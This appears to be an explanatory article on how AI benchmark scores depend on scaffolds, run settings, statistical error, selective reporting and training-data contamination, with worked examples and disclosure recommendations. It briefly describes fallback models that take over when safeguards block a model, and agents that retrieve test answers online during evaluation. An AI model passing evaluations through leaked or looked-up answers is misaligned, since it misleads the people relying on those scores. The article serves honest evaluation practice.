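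Results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, suggest that more engineering doesn't always raise the score. METR estimates "time horizons", or how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model becomes unlikely to complete it. It compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their models, then resampled the results many times to see how often each came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct for Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. METR had connected the two products to its test system with software that it called rough around the edges, so they might do somewhat better if that software were improved. Even so, readers can't assume that a well-known scaffold has inflated a score, or correct for scaffolds by subtracting a standard number of points.

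### Which safety scores move

Scaffolds can also affect tests of bias, truthfulness and other safety properties, which developers often run by sending questions straight to the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct questions with three scaffolds, using 60,112 scored answers from six models on four benchmarks. ReAct and a two-agent scaffold, in which one agent criticises the other's answer, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. That is within the 2-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. Map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate worker and combines their answers, lowered the average by 7.3 points.

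Most of that loss came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and BBQ, a test of social bias. The TruthfulQA score fell from 83.5% to 64.2% with map-reduce. Scores rose on a benchmark that checks whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The average score on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, barely changed, but only because the models' scores moved in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions.

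Part of the drop comes from how map-reduce handled multiple-choice questions, which are used in three of the four benchmarks. It usually left out the answer options when it divided up a question, so the workers answered a different question from the one on the test. Gringras tried a version that gave every worker the options, using 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. A safety score can therefore drop because the scaffold has garbled the test, and a developer that sells a model inside an agent product would need to run its safety tests in that product to find out whether this happens.

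The average can hide problems even when a scaffold looks harmless. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on BBQ questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, where the correct answer is "unknown", but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that contained the answer.

### A shared scaffold or each developer's best

A tester comparing models can run them all in one scaffold or let each developer use the software that suits its model best. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-swe-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the most capable agents can do.

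Using the same scaffold for both models would remove the ambiguity in the earlier Terminal-Bench 4.0 comparison of Fable 5.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If two models have the same instructions, tools and budget, a difference in their scores probably comes from the models. Epoch AI also warns that customising a scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test, which raises the score without making the agent more useful elsewhere. Even a mediocre shared scaffold can give a fair comparison. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% and GPT-5 scored 46% with a scaffold built for coding. With a general-purpose scaffold they scored 34% and 12%. Both scores fell by at least half, but the gap stayed at 22 points.

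There is also a strong case for testing models with their developers' best scaffolds. People who buy a coding agent usually get the model and its software together, so a score for the combination is closer to what they will use. Tests for dangerous abilities also need a good scaffold, since a weak one could hide what the model can do. Starace cites earlier research in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

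A shared scaffold isn't neutral either. Models can adapt to the scaffold they trained in, and *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites research that found proprietary models do best in their own developers' software. Thangarajah and colleagues tested several open models on SWE-bench Verified and found that changing the scaffold could reverse their ranking. In Claude Code, SWE-Lego scored 44.2% and SERA scored 33.4%. In OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, SWE-Lego scored 8.4% and SERA scored 35.8%. SWE-Lego writes its tool requests in a format that OpenCode can't read, so most of its runs there contained no usable action. It scored lower than the base model it was trained from, which got 18.4% in OpenCode. With 500 tasks per score, the gaps between the two models are far too large to be noise, and they are much better evidence of a reversed ranking than the τ-bench results.

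Zhang, Xu and colleagues give a formula that helps to locate the disagreement. If many models run in many scaffolds, the variance of the scores has three parts:

total variance = variance between models + variance between scaffolds + interaction

The interaction is the extent to which some models gain more than others from a particular scaffold. Running every model in the same scaffold removes the scaffold's overall effect from the comparison, but not the interaction. If the interaction is small, as in the Sonnet and GPT-5 figures, the resulting ranking should hold in other scaffolds, but if it is large, as with SWE-Lego, the ranking holds only for the scaffold tested. Finding out which case applies requires testing each model in several scaffolds.

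They go further and argue that, among comparable frontier models on long tasks, scaffolds often cause at least as much variance as models do. That is harder to accept in general, because some of their evidence comes from leaderboards that vendors run, and a list of striking examples tends to overstate the typical effect. *Finding the Right Fit* cites an analysis that found a larger spread across models than across scaffolds, and METR found that the scaffold had almost no effect for Opus 4.5. But scaffolds should be disclosed whichever source of variance is larger, because an undisclosed difference of 10 points matters when the leading models are 5 points apart.

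Zhu and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from confusing tests of models with tests of complete systems. They compare the two to measuring an engine on a test bench and timing a whole car and its driver over a lap, and consider both results valid. They say testers should therefore state which they are comparing, and leaderboards should keep the two in separate tracks. They also object to using one developer's product as the common scaffold, since a rival model's score may then mostly reflect its compatibility with that product.

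A model card should ideally report scores from both a shared scaffold and the developer's own, at least for the agent benchmarks in its headline table. A reader who wants to compare Opus 4.5 with other models on SWE-Bench Pro should start from 45.9%, and a team deciding whether to use it in Claude Code should look at 55.4%. Publishing both also shows how much the result depends on the scaffold. The main drawback is that a second set of runs can be expensive for long tasks, although a developer could run a random subset if it discloses this. A developer that can afford only one scaffold should use a shared one if it wants to claim that its model is better than a rival's, or its own if it wants to show what its product can do.

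### Disclosing a scaffold without its code

Developers may reply that their scaffolds are trade secrets. Companies do put real effort into these systems, and a rival could copy a clever way of compacting context or dividing work among sub-agents. But readers need far less than the code. For each agent score, a card should state at least:

- the scaffold's name and exact version, any changes made for the test, and whether customers can use it
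- the tools available to the model, including any access to the web
- whether the scaffold used a planning phase, sub-agents or context compaction
- how it handled malformed requests and failed actions, and which steps it carried out without the model
- the limits on turns, tokens and time, and what ended a run
- whether the developer tuned the scaffold on this benchmark or on similar tasks
- the score of the same model snapshot on the same tasks in a named public scaffold

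Outside researchers already describe closed software in much this way, without revealing anything that would help a competitor build a scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues could not publish the code of Claude Code, but they state that they used version 2.0.76 with a limit of 100 turns. METR lists the two changes it made to its copies of Claude Code and Codex, which added messages about token use and retries after timeouts. It also reports token budgets of 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR suspected that 8 million was too few for Claude Code, but the result barely changed when it repeated the test with 32 million.

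The secrecy argument is even weaker for products already on sale. A scaffold that runs on a customer's computer has to send its instructions and tool descriptions to the model, and the customer can record them as they are sent. Thangarajah and colleagues did this with a free tool that logs all the traffic between Claude Code and its model. A developer that keeps the same information out of its card is mainly hiding it from readers who lack the time or skill to record it themselves.

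A public-scaffold score matters most when a company uses an internal scaffold that nobody outside it can inspect. xAI's Grok 4 scored between 72% and 75% on SWE-bench Verified with xAI's own scaffold and 58.6% with the public SWE-agent, according to figures that Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected. With the second score, readers can see that about 13 to 16 points may depend on software they can't examine, and they have a result they can try to reproduce.

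A public scaffold may suit a model badly, as OpenCode did SWE-Lego. If so, the difference between the model's scores on the public and private scaffolds exaggerates the private scaffold's contribution. A developer that believes this has happened can say so and report a score from a second public scaffold. It can also publish the share of runs that failed because the scaffold could not read the model's tool requests, which would let readers tell a formatting problem from a lack of ability.

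## Run settings, repeated runs and selective reporting

Even with the model, tasks and scaffold fixed, a score can depend on how much memory the tester's computers allow. Anthropic noticed this when it ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own servers and got scores that did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of faults in the computing environment, and most of those faults were unrelated to the model's ability.

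### How memory limits changed a Terminal-Bench score

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount and killed the task as soon as it used more, so a momentary spike could end a run that was going well. The leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. As the limits loosened, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points.

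Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount cut errors to 2.1% but left the score within the margin of noise, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had passed, that would explain only 1.6 points of the gain, so most of it probably came from runs that could now use memory-intensive approaches. For example, on a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of Python packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The tester's choice of limit can therefore favour one model over another.

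The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Time limits can matter too. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they did not measure this formally.

Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards until the testers have documented and matched their settings. The figure is a rule of thumb. Moderate changes in resources moved the Terminal-Bench score by just under 2 points, and sampling error adds further variation. The company saw the same trend in several of its own models but did not test other developers' models rigorously. Even a 5-point lead is unreliable if one tester enforced resource limits strictly and the other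 had none.

### Effort, temperature, prompts and providers

Most recent models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much text they generate before answering. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* includes the setting in the model's label, "Max, Default Fallback", and reports that the model generated 275 million tokens on the firm's set of tests, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. Each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 on average. A buyer who can't spend that much time or money needs a score at a lower setting.

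A fallback is a second model that takes over when safeguards block the first. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with two older Claude models as fallbacks, and 79.03% if every task that used a fallback counts as a failure. The run used fallbacks on 23 of 267 tasks, and the two percentages imply that 16 of those 23 passed. The higher score is what a customer with the same fallbacks would get, while the lower one is closer to what Fable 5.1 did alone.

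Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures, totalling 60,000 task attempts. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2's score barely changed, at 63.5% and 63.8%.

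A temperature of zero did not make the runs identical, because numerical rounding can vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. In two runs on one task, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens and then slightly different phrases. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

Prompts also vary between testers. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond and found that each worded the instructions differently, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1.0. For open models, which many companies host, the choice of provider can matter more. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each, and found that every model's scores differed between providers. Some providers rejected requests that came too fast, cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than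 they advertised. Requests sent to Amazon Bedrock through an intermediary lost the reasoning effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

Epoch counted errors that persisted after three retries as wrong answers, which it avoids doing in its published results. The comparison therefore overstates how much the choice of provider affects scores in careful testing, but a tester who doesn't check for errors could easily publish a score that counts them as wrong answers. The interface used to reach the model can affect scores in a similar way. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

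### The margin of error of a pass rate

A score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. Suppose a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and treat the questions as independent draws from a large pool of similar ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the score, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the model's score on the whole pool:

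SE = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. For a model that scores 77%, the standard error is sqrt(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 71% to 83%.

When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is about 4.2 points here. The 6-point gap between the highest and lowest averages is 1.4 standard errors, too small to be statistically significant. Epoch saw variation of about this size when it repeated runs with the same settings.

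Miller recommends comparing results question by question when two models have taken the same test. Hard questions tend to be hard for both, so some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. If the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of Epoch's 6-point gap would drop to about 3 points, making the gap borderline significant. It would still be weak evidence, because it is the widest gap among several settings. This kind of comparison is another reason for developers to publish the result for each question.

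The simple formula can also make a score look more precise than it is. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems translated into several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

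The correct interval for a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, such as the 198 in GPQA Diamond. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions like them, and its interval is wider because it accounts for chance in which questions the test's designers chose. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer usually cares about generalized accuracy, because they will use the model on questions that aren't in the test.

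A published margin of error can more than double depending on whether repeated trials of the same task are treated as independent. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's result for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 82% over 445 trials, five on each of 89 tasks. Treating all 445 trials as independent gives a standard error of 1.8 points. But if the model always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, the repeats would add no information about how it performs on other tasks, and the standard error for its accuracy across such tasks would be 4.1 points. The true figure lies between the two, so a card that gives a margin also needs to explain how it was calculated.

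### What repeated runs add

Running each question K times reduces one part of the uncertainty. In Miller's analysis, the variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, is:

variance = (B + W / K) / n

B is how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and W is the average variation between runs on the same question. Increasing K, the number of runs per question, shrinks W / K but leaves B unchanged. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes W twice B. Two runs then cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

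Repeated runs soon stop adding much precision. Epoch AI ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reported 55%, plus or minus 3 points. The formula gives plus or minus 3.5 points for a single run, so the 15 extra runs narrowed the margin by about half a point. Writing more questions would have narrowed it further.

Repeated runs are much more useful for comparing two agents on a fixed set of tasks, though many published improvements are based on one run of each. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times under identical settings, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. With that much variation, they calculate that a tester needs about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

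Scores on a single task can vary far more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense reimbursement task and 0.10 on another.

### One attempt, several attempts or a vote

A developer that runs each task several times can report very different scores from the same results. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and averaging over several runs gives a more precise estimate of the same quantity. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With majority voting, the developer scores only the answer that most attempts agree on.

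If a model solves a task 40% of the time, five independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6⁵) and a 1% chance of five successes (0.4⁵). Requiring at least three successes out of five lowers the success rate from 40% to 32%. If the model solves the task 60% of the time, the same rule raises the success rate to 68%.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which narrows the gap between pass@5 and pass^5. In its own scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 under 1%. The actual gap was narrower because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

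Pass@5 suits a user who can easily check every attempt, for example with a complete set of tests. Without such a check, the user doesn't know which of the five answers to keep. Some developers have software choose one attempt, often called "best of k", and that score depends on how well the software chooses. Voting needs no checker, but it works only when answers can match exactly, which usually rules out long programs but not numbers. A best-of-five score for the developer's own model isn't comparable with a rival's pass@1, even if the card lists them side by side.

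### Why the best of several equal variants looks better

Developers usually finish training with several candidate versions of a model. If they test all of them and publish the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, even if the candidates are equally good.

Suppose N variants have the same true score, and chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, then:

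expected best score = true score + c × σ

The multiplier c depends only on N. For two variants it is 1/√π, or 0.56. The last column uses the 1.5-point standard deviation from the SWE-bench Verified runs:

| Variants tested | c | Expected excess, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 |

The ten runs of Devstral-2 fit this formula well. They had a mean of 63.5% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the formula predicts a best run of 65.2%. The actual best was 65.0%. A developer that published only that run would be reporting a real result, but one that overstated the model's mean score by 1.5 points.

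When the variants differ in quality, testing them also helps the developer find a better model, so part of the gain is real. Rerunning the top-scoring variant and publishing only the new result removes the part of the gain that came from luck in the first runs.

### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by asking users to vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could privately test many unreleased variants there and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models.

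*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much a second try could help by entering two identical copies of one model on LMArena's leaderboard. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference is noise because the intervals overlap. That is correct, since each rating had a margin of about 20 points. But a company that can publish the higher of two such ratings will, on average, report a higher score than if it had entered the model once.

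The size of the gain is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since LMArena runs the site and several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters models on it. LMArena's argument about new votes is sound, but a rating tends to get the most attention in the days after a launch, before many new votes have arrived.

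When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" came second on the LMArena leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. It was not the Maverick model that people could download. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that the public version ranked below months-old rivals when LMArena tested it.

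A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its benchmark results. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder reported the interview in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. A snapshot identifier beside each score would have shown that the scores came from different models.

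The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a rating listed before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. It also marks ratings from pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after release. Companies may still test several variants and see the results privately, and the policy doesn't require them to publish how many they tried, so that number has to come from the model card.

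### Missing benchmarks and borrowed scores

A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report, for example by running twenty and publishing only the twelve that went well. Outsiders can rarely tell when this has happened. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests. They probably left these tests out because leading models now get nearly everything right on them, but a developer could also drop a test to save money or to hide a weak result.

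*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for statistical evidence that developers tune their models to the benchmarks they report, or report only flattering ones. Either practice should make models look stronger on reported benchmarks, so the paper compared models' estimated abilities on 9 benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and 10 that they had not. The difference was not statistically significant. However, with only 19 benchmarks, the method could miss a moderate effect, and an average across many models is weak evidence about any single card.

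Comparisons with rivals have a related weakness, because developers often copy a rival's score instead of running the test. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 reports Fable 5's average over five trials at maximum effort but takes competitors' scores from the competitors' publications. A table by R&D World (2026) lists Fable 5 at 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPT-5.5 at 83.4%. The GPT-5.5 score comes from OpenAI's launch materials and a run in OpenAI's own scaffold, so the 0.9-point gap is very weak evidence that Fable 5 is better at the benchmark's tasks. A launch score can also become badly out of date, as GPT-5's did on SWE-Bench Pro.

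Published standard errors help readers decide which comparisons to trust. Vellum reproduces Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, Opus 5 29.0%, Fable 5 24.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. Fable 5.1's lead of more than 23 points is too large to be chance. The other three scores are within 7 points of one another, and the standard error of a gap between two of them is 5 to 6 points, so their order is uncertain.

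### What to publish beside the score

An entry for an invented model on a 500-task benchmark shows what a card should include:

- Settings: high reasoning effort, default temperature, the benchmark's standard prompt, and at most 1 million tokens and 60 minutes per task. Each task had the recommended memory, with a ceiling of three times that amount. The developer used its own public interface, with no fallback model.
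- Runs: five per task. The score is pass@1, averaged over all runs.
- Score and interval: 71.2%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.5 points for tasks like these, calculated from the 500 task averages.
- Failures excluded: 12 of 2,500 runs, all because of server faults. Counting them as wrong would give 70.9%.
- Variants tried: six snapshots. The developer chose the one with the highest score, then ran it again for the published result.
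- Benchmarks run but not reported: three of 14, each named, with the reason for leaving it out.

Disclosing most of this takes no extra work, since the developer already has the information. The line on excluded failures can matter a great deal, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7 on GAIA.

Developers are most likely to resist the last two items. They run many small internal tests during training, and a full list would be long and of little use to readers. A narrower rule would cover only public benchmarks run on any snapshot that the developer considered releasing. Outsiders can't verify that such a list is complete, but an auditor or a former employee could later show that it isn't.

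## Contamination: what was checked, and what was not

A developer can publish every setting and every run and still report a misleading score if the model has already met the test. Contamination is a model's exposure to a benchmark's tasks or answers, either in training or during the test itself. How much it raises a score depends on what the model saw and how well it would have done anyway. As a formula:

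inflation = m × (r − p)

A leak raises a benchmark score by m(r − p), where m is the share of tasks that leaked, r is the model's success rate on those tasks after the exposure, and p is the rate it would have had without the exposure. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark leaked and the model now passes 95% of those tasks. If it could have passed 90% of them unaided, the leak adds 1 percentage point to the score. If it could have passed only 30%, the leak adds 13. Nobody can observe p directly, so a check can often detect a leak without measuring its effect on the score.

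### Five routes into a score

The most obvious route to contamination is an exact copy of a task and its answer in the training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks to code repositories, forums and other datasets, so a developer that avoids the official files may still collect the questions elsewhere. A model can give a memorised answer however hard the question is, so exact copies inflate scores most on hard tasks.

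Training data can also include material about a task, such as a forum thread or the release notes of the software involved. Even one useful detail from this material can be enough for a model to pass. On the Pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model that has memorized the required function name can pass, while an equally capable model that hasn't will probably fail.

Close variants are tasks that someone has reworded, translated or slightly altered. *DVD* (2026), a paper on detecting them, warns that they have become more common as developers use models to generate training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, cites experiments in which training on altered test questions raised scores almost as much as training on clean material from the same field. A model can learn the method as well as the answer from variants, so some of the gain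 may carry over to new questions.

A developer can also train a model on a benchmark's format without using any of its tasks. This slightly raises the success rate on every task, and part of the improvement may be real skill. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens recorded as developers worked with Cursor's agents. According to Epoch AI, Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from real Cursor sessions. Grok 4.5 therefore practised the kind of work that CursorBench tests, even if none of the benchmark's sessions were in its training data. That helps people who use the model in Cursor, but its CursorBench score is a poor guide to how it would compare with other models in a different editor.

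In the fifth route, a model with web access finds the answers online during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides this into three levels. At the mildest, search results include web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or question numbers. At the next, the model retrieves context about the question that narrows the search. At the worst, it retrieves the question together with its answer and only has to copy it. This route needs no exposure in training, so it can inflate the score of a model older than the benchmark. It affects only runs with web access, which is a reason to report scores with and without tools separately.

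### Searching and filtering the training data

Developers can check their own training data, which outsiders usually can't see, for leaked benchmark tasks. In a text-overlap search, the developer looks for distinctive runs of words from each task and flags the documents that contain them. Anthropic did this for its April 2026 model card on Claude Mythos Preview and found that most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts, were in its training data.

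A match is strong evidence of exposure if the text is distinctive enough, but an answer like "42" will match by chance. The absence of a match is weaker evidence that there was no exposure, because a search for exact wording misses paraphrases. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) notes that translated questions are also hard to catch by comparing surface text.

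Canary strings, long random sequences that a benchmark's designers put in its files, make the search easier. Developers can discard any document that contains the string, and a model that can recite it has almost certainly trained on such a document. OpenAI recommends strict filtering by canary string and password protection for published test sets. But people who copy a question to a forum often leave the canary behind, so the filter will miss the copy. A model may also have seen the questions even if it fails to recite the string.

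Filtering removes only what these searches find, so it misses whatever they miss. For tests with pictures, Anthropic drops any training sample whose image matches a test image by perceptual hash, a fingerprint based on how the picture looks. It also filters SWE-bench tasks from its training data, yet it saw signs of memorisation in all three SWE-bench variants it checked. If a developer says only that it filtered the data, readers can't tell how much test material remains.

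### Comparing scores on matched tasks

Another approach is to compare a model's score on tasks it may have seen with its score on tasks it can't have seen. The simplest version uses dates. If a model does much worse on tasks published after its training cutoff, memory may have raised its score on the older ones. The new tasks may also just be harder. A control model that is too old to have seen either set can help to separate the two explanations:

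estimated inflation = (old score − new score, tested model) − (old score − new score, control)

Suppose the tested model scores 80% on the old tasks and 65% on the new ones, while the control scores 50% and 45%. The tested model drops 15 points and the control drops 5, so the estimated effect of contamination is 10 points. This estimate assumes that extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one model is much more capable than the other.

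Sometimes the dates alone rule out memorised answers. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, on which Anthropic reported a score of 97.6% for Mythos Preview, took place on 21 and 22 March, after the model's training cutoff. However, the olympiad has only six problems, and a new problem can still resemble an old one.

A benchmark with public and private portions allows a similar comparison. A much higher public score suggests that the public tasks leaked, but only if the two portions are equally hard. Equal scores don't rule out a leak if the private tasks are easier, because the leak could have raised the public score to match the private one.

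Testers can also rewrite the tasks so that a memorised answer becomes wrong. After finding the CharXiv questions in its training data, Anthropic altered 100 of them by hand. One kind of change asked for the second-lowest series on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score.

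That conclusion is reasonable for a large effect and weaker for a small one. A score of 86% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Since all three models improved, the altered questions may also have been slightly easier, which could hide a modest drop from memorized answers no longer helping. The method also can't detect familiarity with the charts themselves, because a model that has learned what a chart contains can answer either version of the question.

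### Testing for memory from outside

Researchers without access to the training data have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on the test questions. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on than to other text. Membership-inference methods therefore measure the probability a model assigns to each word of a test question, then compare the result with that for text unlikely to have been in the training data.

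These methods work badly on modern models. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which the measurements for seen and unseen text became hard to tell apart and small changes in wording changed the verdict. *Beyond the Black Box* describes research on how later training from human feedback erases the signals these methods need.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested statistical methods for detecting contamination on models that had been through several stages of training, including OLMo 2, an open model. None of the methods could reliably tell which split of a benchmark a developer had trained on. On commercial models, they could detect differences only between model families. The paper concludes that a clear record of the training data remains the best basis for claims about contamination, with statistical tests as supporting evidence.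 If so, tests by outsiders can't replace a developer's disclosure of its training data.

A negative result from an unreliable check is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. Suppose 50 out of 100 benchmarks are contaminated, and a check detects 60% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. Then 65 benchmarks would pass, of which 45 are clean and 20 are contaminated. The check would have reduced the contaminated share only from 50% to 31%. To interpret "we found no contamination", readers need to know how often the check detects contamination that the tester has planted.

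Other probes check whether the model can produce something it could have learned only from the test. *Beyond the Black Box* covers one called TS-Guessing, which hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and prompts the model to fill it in. Even a model that can work out the right answer has no good way to deduce the exact wording of a wrong one.

### What OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified found

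OpenAI ran a much more elaborate probe before it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had become suspicious because its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 nearly impossible tasks. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and a guess that it was introduced in version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, a web framework. Django's release notes list it under 4.1.

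OpenAI treats this as a sign of contamination, though the model could have learned about the parameter from Django's public release notes without seeing the benchmark. A search of the training data for benchmark questions wouldn't have found those notes, but the effect on the score could be similar either way. The 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 would otherwise have failed all of them, outside knowledge raised its score by 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score had gained in the six months before the audit. The effect is probably smaller, since a model can sometimes guess a name that a test requires.

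To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure had five steps:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, its description, the original programmers' repair and the hidden tests.
2. It questioned the target model for up to 15 turns. It could change the instructions and the question, or write the opening words of the model's answer.
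3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new, task-specific information the answer contained and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 used the earlier turns to plan its next attempt.
4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much in its questions.
5. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

The check in step 4 matters because the questioner could see the answers. If it gave a hint, the target model could have repeated the hint and appeared to remember the answer.

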